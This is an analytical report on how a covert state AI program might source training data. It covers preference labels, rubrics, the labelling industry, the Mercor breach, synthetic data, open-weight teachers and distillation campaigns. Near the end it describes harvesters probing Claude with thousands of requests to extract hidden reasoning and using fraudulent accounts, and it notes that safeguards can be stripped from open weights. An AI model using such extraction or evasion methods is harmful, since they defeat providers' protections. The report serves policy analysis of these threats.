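Suppose someone asks whether to repot an orchid that is in flower. Answer a says to wait until the flowers drop and explains why, while answer b gives a short history of orchids. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 82% that a person would choose answer a. If the labeller does choose answer a, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller chooses answer b, training moves them closer together, and the adjustment is about four and a half times as large because the prediction was further off.

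The finished reward model then does the job of the automatic checker in reinforcement learning. Because the main model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability before this stage, and β is a small constant. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can also skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the labels.

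### How many labels developers used

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used about 65,000 comparisons of summaries.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports about 1.4 million.

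Even 1.4 million comparisons would not cost a state much. At five minutes each, they would take about 117,000 hours, or roughly 60 people working for a year. The labels go out of date, though. Meta collected its labels in weekly batches because its reward model became less accurate as the main model's answers changed. A program would therefore need to keep its labellers or bring them back for each new model.

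The labels made a big difference to InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. So a program with no human judgements might be badly held back, but a fairly small team can supply enough to avoid that.

### AI judges and written criteria

Developers have since handed much of the judging to models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles and asked it which of two answers fitted them better. The model supplied about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness, and people supplied about 135,000 on helpfulness.

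Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one model on human preferences and another on a model's preferences, then asked people to compare their outputs with those of a baseline that had received only supervised fine-tuning. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. In a conversation test, 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI feedback were harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

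These were short tasks that most readers could judge, so the result may not carry over to difficult expert work. AI judges also have biases. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tend to prefer their own writing, which is a problem for a program that uses one model as both writer and judge. Human labels may still help. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a well-chosen mixture of human and AI labels trained a better reward model than either kind alone.

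For expert work, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. 凤凰网 describes a project run by the data company Mercor in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal. Each item took hours, and another worker reviewed it. A model can then use the checklist to grade as many attempts as the developer likes.

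*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much work it takes to write rubrics. It is a test of medical advice, not a training set, but it uses the same kind of rubrics. For 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation.

Models can also draft rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. It did better when its answers were graded against rubrics than when a judge gave each answer one overall score. But the drafts were more useful when the model writing them had a reference answer, so expert knowledge still helped.

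DeepSeek's near-total reliance on written criteria for V4 fits this trend. Writing 10,000 expert rubrics for a secret program, at five hours each including review, would occupy 25 people for a year and cost $7.5 million at $150 an hour. The program might well want ten times as many, but even that would cost less than half a percent of what it had spent on chips.

### Which goals need human judgement

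Chatbots probably need more preference labels than any other AI product, because they have to please millions of people who disagree about how long, warm or cautious an answer should be. No program can check tone, and a model's predictions of what people like may be slightly wrong in ways that drive customers away.

A program meant to speed up AI research can do without much of this data. Its staff will put up with a curt model if the code works, and tests can grade much of the coding. The staff still need the model to understand instructions and report honestly on what it has done, but 40 contractors were enough to make a lot of progress on understanding instructions in 2022.

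The judgements that remain are harder, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion or which of two research ideas deserves a month of the cluster's time. The program's own researchers are the obvious people to make them, but grading takes time away from their research. A rubric may not help much either, since a researcher who could write down what makes an idea promising would already have solved a good part of the problem.

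Military planning has even fewer automatic checks. A state can order officers to grade plans, but their preferences may only teach the model to agree with existing doctrine. The supply of people who know the right answer could limit training for this goal, and buying more labels from anyone else would not help.

### The labelling industry in 2026

Lawful developers buy most of their human judgement from a few specialised companies. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on these companies. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, profiled the largest of them in August 2026. The table uses Contrary Research's figures, except for Mercor's revenue, which comes from a financial document summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), and Mercor's worker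 count, which comes from Mercor itself.

| Company | Reported revenue | People in its network |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 | Over 1 million |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Over 5 million |
| Handshake | $1 billion a year at its 2026 pace | 18 million students and alumni |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | – |
| micro1 | $500 million a year at its August 2026 pace | – |
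| Turing | About $300 million a year | Over 3 million |

The networks are much larger than the active workforces. 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 people work through Mercor in a week, less than 1% of its network. Business Insider reported that in late 2025 Mercor managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total. That averages about $50 each a day, so many of them can't have been working full days.

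Pay depends on expertise. Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertises $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports a top advertised rate more than double Data Annotation's. Contrary Research says most competitors pay workers in poorer countries about $5 an hour. Sama, one of the best-known companies of the older kind, is closing, and *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the liquidation in November.

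Workers often don't know whose model they are training. One Mercor contractor told reporters that managers spoke only of "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. Contractors had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on their computers. Data Annotation's website does not mention Surge, and Surge has said it is secretive because its customers demand it.

Some details have become public despite this secrecy. Contractors told Business Insider that they had been ranking rival models' answers for Meta on a project codenamed Musen. In July 2025, two documents for Surge's workers leaked, including a list of websites to use and avoid when training Anthropic's Claude.

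### Labelling in China

China has plenty of people for routine labelling. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, quoted an expert's estimate that the country had nearly 2 million labellers a few years ago, when the market was worth 5.08 billion yuan ($713 million) a year. That is at most about 2,500 yuan a year for each labeller, while a labeller in Hangzhou could earn around 10,000 yuan a month. Both figures can be right only if most of the labellers worked part-time.

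Many labelling centres are in poor rural areas, where wages and rents are lower. Most of the work is simple, such as drawing boxes around cars in photographs, but Sixth Tone also describes workers scoring conversations by how well a model's responses fit human values. A state could move some of this preference labelling into a closed facility without much trouble. At Hangzhou wages, employing 60 people for a year would cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million.

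The supply of expert judgement is less developed in China. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts Chinese spending on the most advanced data at between one and two billion yuan, or very roughly $140 million to $280 million. It also describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price had fallen to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest.

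The industry is changing quickly, with government support. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance now run platforms that recruit teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals. A task can take hours and pays 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70). In June 2026, the National Data Administration called for industry experts to do more annotation, including for reinforcement learning.

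Chinese developers also buy from American companies, which is mostly legal. The estimate of $500 million a year in the previous section comes from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on figures from Tencent and ByteDance executives, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The estimate is therefore second-hand, and the entrepreneurs may be biased because they sell labels. Mercor gets only about 2% of its revenue from Chinese developers, but Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more of them as customers.

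If an agreement or an American law ended these sales, a secret program would be harmed less than a company making a general-purpose product, because the program needs experts in fewer subjects. The state could also assign people from its universities, laboratories and army without advertising the jobs.

### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular tool that connects applications to AI services. Mercor used the tool. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a security breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The company said it had moved quickly to contain the damage and that outside investigators were at work.

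A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, far more than Mercor had confirmed. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' claims to break the data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

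Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to the Wired story *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026). Contractors on one Meta project heard only that Mercor was reassessing its scope. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that Mercor also faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over personal data by late April.

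Mercor's customers worried most that the hack had exposed their methods. The Next Web says they may have lost their criteria for selecting data, their instructions to labellers and their training strategies. Nobody has shown publicly that the hackers obtained any of these, and Wired said it was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor much. If the breakdown is accurate, almost three quarters of the material was interviews and identity documents, which would be little use for training a model.

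The size of the stolen data is a poor guide to its value. Ten thousand rubrics of a thousand words each would take up about 50 megabytes, roughly one part in 80,000 of what the hackers claimed to have taken. The total would be about the same whether or not it included a developer's most useful criteria.

According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, the company's valuation soon doubled. But Meta's pause was still in place in July.

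### Stealing judgement or buying it

The breach shows that a secret program's suppliers can be attractive targets. Several leading developers had given project material to the same company, so one intrusion could reveal something about all of them. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the hackers were allegedly asking $1 million for a copy of the data, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. Kannegieter expects fast-following developers to try to obtain such data and wants the American government to help protect the companies that make it.

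A thief would probably gain more from rubrics than from preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers someone preferred, and if those answers came from another developer's model, they may not contain the mistakes that the program's model makes. A good rubric for financial analysis, however, can be used to grade any financial analysis, including one written by the program's model. The instructions given to labellers could also save a program months of working out what to ask labellers for.

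Stolen criteria would be much less useful for goals that lawful developers don't share. Mercor's customers have presumably paid for a great deal of judgement about legal advice and spreadsheets, but much less about planning a naval blockade. A secret program would still have to write its own rubrics for such tasks.

Large purchases of human judgement are hard to keep secret. Fifty thousand hours of expert work would require about 200 contractors if each worked an hour a day, and all of them would see examples of what the buyer wanted its model to learn. The orders can also reveal what the buyer is planning. Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A lawful company can make such a request as part of a commercial plan, but under an agreement that restricted AI research, a similar request from an unfamiliar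 buyer would be a reason to ask questions.

The supplier is better placed to ask about a customer than its workers, who may know only that they are working for "the client". Dagher proposes requiring American vendors to establish who owns a customer and what the data will train before they sell to it. Such checks are more practical for data vendors than for a company with millions of users, because the vendors have only a handful of large customers and, by one count, four American companies hold more than 75% of the market.

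Those checks would not cover a vendor inside the cheating state or the program's own employees, so they are more useful the more outside expertise the program needs. A program can use its own staff if it needs 25 people to write rubrics about machine learning. If its model must also do the work of lawyers, chemists and bankers, the program has to involve many more people, most of whom have other jobs and colleagues they might tell.

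## Synthetic data made inside the program

A program could involve fewer people by making synthetic data with a model on its own chips, because nobody outside would have to sell it anything or see what it asks for. Some synthetic data is limited to what that model has already learned, but several ways of generating the data bring in information from outside the model.

### Where the new information comes from

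The simplest method is to rewrite existing text. For example, a model might turn a rambling forum thread about a leaking radiator into questions and answers. The facts come from the thread, so the model only has to interpret it correctly, and a second model trained on enough of these rewrites can end up with far more knowledge than the first. The rewriting model doesn't have to be large either. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), from Meta, found that rewriting models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. Rewriting gives the second model several wordings of each fact, whereas repeating the original page would give it the same wording each time. Rewriting can't add facts missing from the source, such as a repair that nobody in the thread mentioned.

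A model can also write new text about a seed topic, for example a textbook passage that explains tides to a twelve-year-old. The facts, and any mistakes, come from the teacher's own parameters. *BeyondWeb* (2025) gives two well-known examples, Microsoft's Phi models and an open collection called Cosmopedia. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of composed and ordinary text, beat much larger ones. This is good evidence that composing text passes on knowledge efficiently, but it gives little reason to think a student can overtake its teacher this way, because small students can improve a lot and still be below the teacher's level.

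When a task can be checked automatically, the program can have a model attempt it many times and train only on the attempts that pass. DeepSeek used this method to collect 600,000 reasoning examples for R1. Each check adds at most one bit of information that the model did not have. If a model solves a kind of problem 2% of the time, training on its successes should raise that rate, so a model can become better than the one that generated its data, even if that was an earlier version of itself. The model can't learn from problems it never solves, because they produce no examples to train on.

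In self-play, a model competes against copies of itself, and the rules of the game determine who wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, starting from the rules alone, and became stronger than any human player. The opponent improves along with the player, so the games don't become too easy. In a version for software, one copy of a model might plant a bug in a working program and another copy try to repair it, with the program's tests used to check the repair.

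Self-play is harder to use where nobody can write down the rules. A state could run its model through a million simulated naval battles, but the model would learn to win under the simulator's assumptions about missiles, weather and morale, and more battles would not correct any assumptions that are wrong.

### Model collapse

Some researchers argue that training on model-written text eventually ruins a model. The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then went through the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and generated the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model in the series.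 That model generated the dataset for its successor, and so on.

They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each prediction, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34, but the later models, which saw no real articles, lost some of this improvement. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something that existed in more than 100 languages. In a second version of the experiment, each new model also saw a random 10% of the original articles, and the decline was minor.

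Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand is about falconry, and each model writes a thousand documents for the next. The chance that none of them is about falconry is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about falconry, and the subject is lost to every later model too. A larger sample would protect falconry but still lose proportionally rarer subjects. Each model also makes errors, which the next one learns as facts. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, for a simple statistical model with a fixed sample size, the variety in the data eventually shrinks to nothing.

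The proof assumes that each model learns only from the previous model's output. This requires discarding all earlier data at every step, including everything that people wrote, which no competent developer would do on purpose.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping the old data when adding synthetic data. They pretrained a series of small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The models got worse with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good as the first or improved slightly when the new stories were added to the old ones.

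It isn't enough for the data to grow. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the original stories with larger and larger synthetic collections, the models still declined, only more slowly. They also worked out why in a much simpler setting, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's output. If the first model's error is 1, the error after n rounds is:

- n, if each round's data replaces the last
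- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if the data is all synthetic but grows each round
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the new data joins the old

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds about 1.65, however many rounds there are. When data accumulates, each new round is a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less.

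These models were tiny, with at most 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. Keeping the old data also worked less well for images. A model that generated faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses, although its faces continued to vary in major ways. So keeping the old data seems to prevent a general breakdown but not every loss of rare detail.

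Later researchers have disagreed about whether collapse is a serious danger, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. One covers any case where synthetic data makes a model worse, while another requires that the model's error would keep growing without limit. Two teams looked at the same chart, in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off, and one called it collapse while the other called it evidence that collapse is avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic assumptions, particularly that old data is deleted, but that the loss of rare material is a real problem.

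The most worrying theoretical result is a proof, described in *Context Collapse* (2026), that mixing in as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a similar result and suggests that a developer may need fresh real data in every round to stay safe in the long run. A plausible reason is that synthetic data contains systematic errors, which don't average out as more is added. However, these results concern where improvement would eventually stop, and a model may improve a lot before then.

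Checking synthetic data before using it also helps. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this in simple linear models and finds that filtering can make each new model better than the last, at least for a while. The result depends on the checker's bias and strictness and on the amount of synthetic data. Over many rounds, the checker's errors become the main problem. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) derives a limit on the damage. The model's true long-run reward is at most C√(2ε) below the reward the checker gives it, where C is the largest possible reward and ε measures how far the checker's verdicts are from the truth. If ε is 0.005, the shortfall is at most 10% of C. That is tolerable for software with good tests, but ε might be much larger for a checker of business strategy, and nobody would know its value.

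A secret program has little reason to worry about model collapse. It can store its original corpus cheaply, and it would probably train only a few generations of models, whereas the theoretical losses become large after dozens. Its old web crawls also contain less AI-written text than anything it could collect now. Losing rare knowledge is a greater concern. If the program needs its model to know an obscure branch of materials science, it should keep the original papers in the training mix.

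### How much synthetic text helps

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* has the most systematic evidence. The Meta team trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary web text, rewritten web text and composed textbooks. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained only on ordinary text. But with a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text, models with larger data budgets reached the same loss five to ten times as fast. Textbooks alone gave clearly worse results in many subjects, especially when there was little text. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

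The gain of five to ten times probably doesn't apply in full to a frontier model. The whole study took a little over 100,000 chip-hours, on the order of 100 per model, so the models were small. Large developers also filter their web text carefully, which may leave less for rewriting to improve. Still, the result fits with what developers do. Models wrote almost exactly 30% of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, and *BeyondWeb* notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5.

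The gains are easier to see in later training stages. Singhal and colleagues trained models on agent sessions, and Prime Intellect trained models on attempts by GLM-5.1. The models clearly improved in both cases, but other models had produced the data, so neither result shows a model surpassing its teacher.

The program in the worked example doesn't need a large gain from rewritten text. Even at the low estimate of usable web text, repeating data hurt only about as much as losing 12% of its compute. Rewritten text could replace many of those repeats, which would be worthwhile if rewriting takes less compute than it saves.

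### Trading compute for data

Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, the total is:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 0.12% of the 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the hidden cluster could perform in a hundred days. If the chips were as efficient at generating text as at training, the cluster could do the job in under three hours. They are usually less efficient, because a model generates one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching its parameters from memory. If they were a tenth as efficient, the job would take a little over a day, or 1.2% of the hundred days.

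So rewriting would justify the computing it uses if it recovered even a quarter of that 12% loss. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters, the size that the Meta team found sufficient, could write the same 10 trillion tokens with less than a tenth of the computing.

When the model makes long attempts at difficult tasks, however, the program discards most of what it writes. If 2% of attempts succeed, the model has to write about 50 tokens for each one the program keeps, assuming successes and failures are equally long. The program may also want to use its largest model, because a smaller one might never succeed. The table gives the cost of a trillion tokens that are good enough to keep, without allowing for inefficient writing.

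| Material | Writer's active parameters | Tokens written per token kept | Share of the hundred-day budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | 8 billion | 1 | 0.001% |
| Rewritten web pages | 100 billion | 1 | 0.01% |
| Attempts that succeed half the time | 100 billion | 2 | 0.02% |
| Attempts that succeed 2% of the time | 100 billion | 50 | 0.6% |
| Attempts that succeed 2% of the time | 2.5 trillion | 50 | 15% |

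If writing is ten times less efficient than training, a trillion tokens of the most compute-intensive kind would take more than the entire compute budget. The program probably wouldn't need that many. Singhal and colleagues found that the benefit of fine-tuning had nearly levelled off at 100 billion tokens, which would use 1.5% of the budget without the tenfold penalty and 15% with it. Failed attempts also have some value in reinforcement learning. Even so, the program could produce nearly unlimited rewritten text with a few days of chip time, whereas producing successful attempts at very hard problems would compete with training for chip time, the program's scarcest resource.

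Synthetic data could make up for a shortage of data, but generating it takes more chips, which the agreement does restrict. The agreement therefore still limits the program.

### Open-weight models as private teachers

The program needs a capable model to do all this writing. It could use one from its state's own companies or download an open-weight model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published the weights of one of the best, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection could transfer in under 40 minutes. The model would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s, and perhaps 50 could run it comfortably. At 50 H100s per copy, the hidden cluster could run 10,000 copies at once.

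Once a model's weights are public, its developer can never again withdraw the model or control who uses it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model on private systems that no one monitors.

Running a downloaded model doesn't involve its developer either. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the leading Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu, so Z.ai had no record of what CAISI asked. A secret program could do the same, and its download would look like any other.

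Developers usually keep their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. But a program with an open model's weights can use the model to rewrite the program's own corpus, produce reasoning traces and grade answers. It can also record the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which gives a student model more information than the chosen token alone.

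An agreement could ban new open-weight releases, which would limit how good the program's free teachers become. Such a ban would be controversial. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban also would not affect models people had already downloaded, so the quality of the best open model on the day of the agreement matters a lot.

### How far behind the best open models are

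On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured each open model's lag from the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as well on a broad index of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open model. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

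Others have found larger gaps. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had studied earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compares models' hacking skills.

| Published in 2026 | Source | Open model | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| May | Epoch AI | Best since January | Overall | 4 |
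| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| September | Mozilla | Best available | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 |

The gap depends heavily on the tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. It scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software tools into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how useful a model would be as a teacher. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, which makes the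 true gap larger.

A program that starts from open models therefore begins three to eight months behind the public frontier, without having gathered any data of its own. Under the strict draft, the best lawful models would stop improving, so the program would only have to make up that lag to match them. Under Plan A, lawful developers would keep improving their models with about 200 times the program's chips, and the starting point would matter less each year.

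The program could skip collecting pretraining data by further training an open model, as Prime Intellect did with Zhipu's. But this would save little of its computing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the hidden cluster could do nearly 300 times as much in a hundred days. The program would probably get more from training a much larger model of its own, with the open model as its teacher.

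The teacher's level doesn't have to limit the new model's abilities in mathematics or programming, where checks can pick out work that is better than the teacher's usual output. It also doesn't limit what the new model can learn from the original text. The limit is more serious for work that can't be checked easily, such as choosing which research idea to pursue. A closed model that is several months ahead might give better advice on that, but the program can't download it, and the provider would receive every question the program asked.

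## Harvesting the outputs of foreign models

A program can learn from a closed model by sending it questions and training on the answers. Harvesting means doing this without permission, and providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build rival models this way. American companies accuse Chinese developers of harvesting on a huge scale, and three American agencies believe those developers depend on it. If the agencies are right, answers from foreign models might be the one kind of data that a secret program could not replace.

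### What a teacher's answers contain

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer. For a language model, training reduces this quantity at each position in the text:

loss = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability that v is the next token, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

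Suppose the text so far is "The roof leaks because of the". The teacher gives "flashing" 50%, "gutter" 30% and "tiles" 20%, while the student gives them 20%, 20% and 60%. The loss is 0.36, and training corrects all three of the student's probabilities at once.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. If that was "flashing", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and training raises the probability of "flashing" and lowers that of every other token, including "gutter", to which the student already gave too little probability. In another answer the teacher might pick "gutter", so over enough text the two methods push the student in the same direction, but the text is a much noisier signal. Estimating the 30% to within about three percentage points would take about 230 answers to the same prompt.

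Full probabilities also let the teacher correct the student's own work. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher gives its probabilities at each point, which shows the student where it went wrong. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had already trained on text from a teacher and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours, while matching the teacher's probabilities raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800. That saving is very attractive for a program short of chips, but the method needs a teacher whose weights the program holds.

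Providers of closed models also hide much of the text, particularly the reasoning traces, which are the most useful part for training a student model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude now summarises its reasoning, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the reasoning traces of the company's models as protected.

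Harvesters have tried to get the full traces anyway. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over 12,000 test requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

A harvester can also have a teacher write tasks, solutions and tests, and judge other models' answers, as Anthropic accuses Zhipu of doing with Claude. The harvester doesn't need to see the teacher's hidden reasoning for these uses, which replace some of the most expensive human work in post-training.

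### The campaigns that American companies have reported

The first large disclosure was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek's share was tiny, but some of its requests used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics.

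In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about a bigger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba. In the letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000, while the security publication Lawfare puts it at more than 25,000.

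SCSP adds the two disclosures to get a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. The figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. SCSP's total is lower because Anthropic rounded its February total down.

A later figure of about 190 million is the sum of separate counts for five developers in the threat report Anthropic published on September 10. Anthropic doesn't give that total itself. Alibaba accounts for about 80% of it.

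| Disclosure (2026) | Developer | Period covered | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | – | 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | – | 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | – | 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
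| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding every row would probably count some exchanges twice. Without double counting, Anthropic's counts total between 206 million and 235 million exchanges.

Other providers have reported less. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI said in September that it had stopped a campaign, active since early July, to extract its models' reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

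The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

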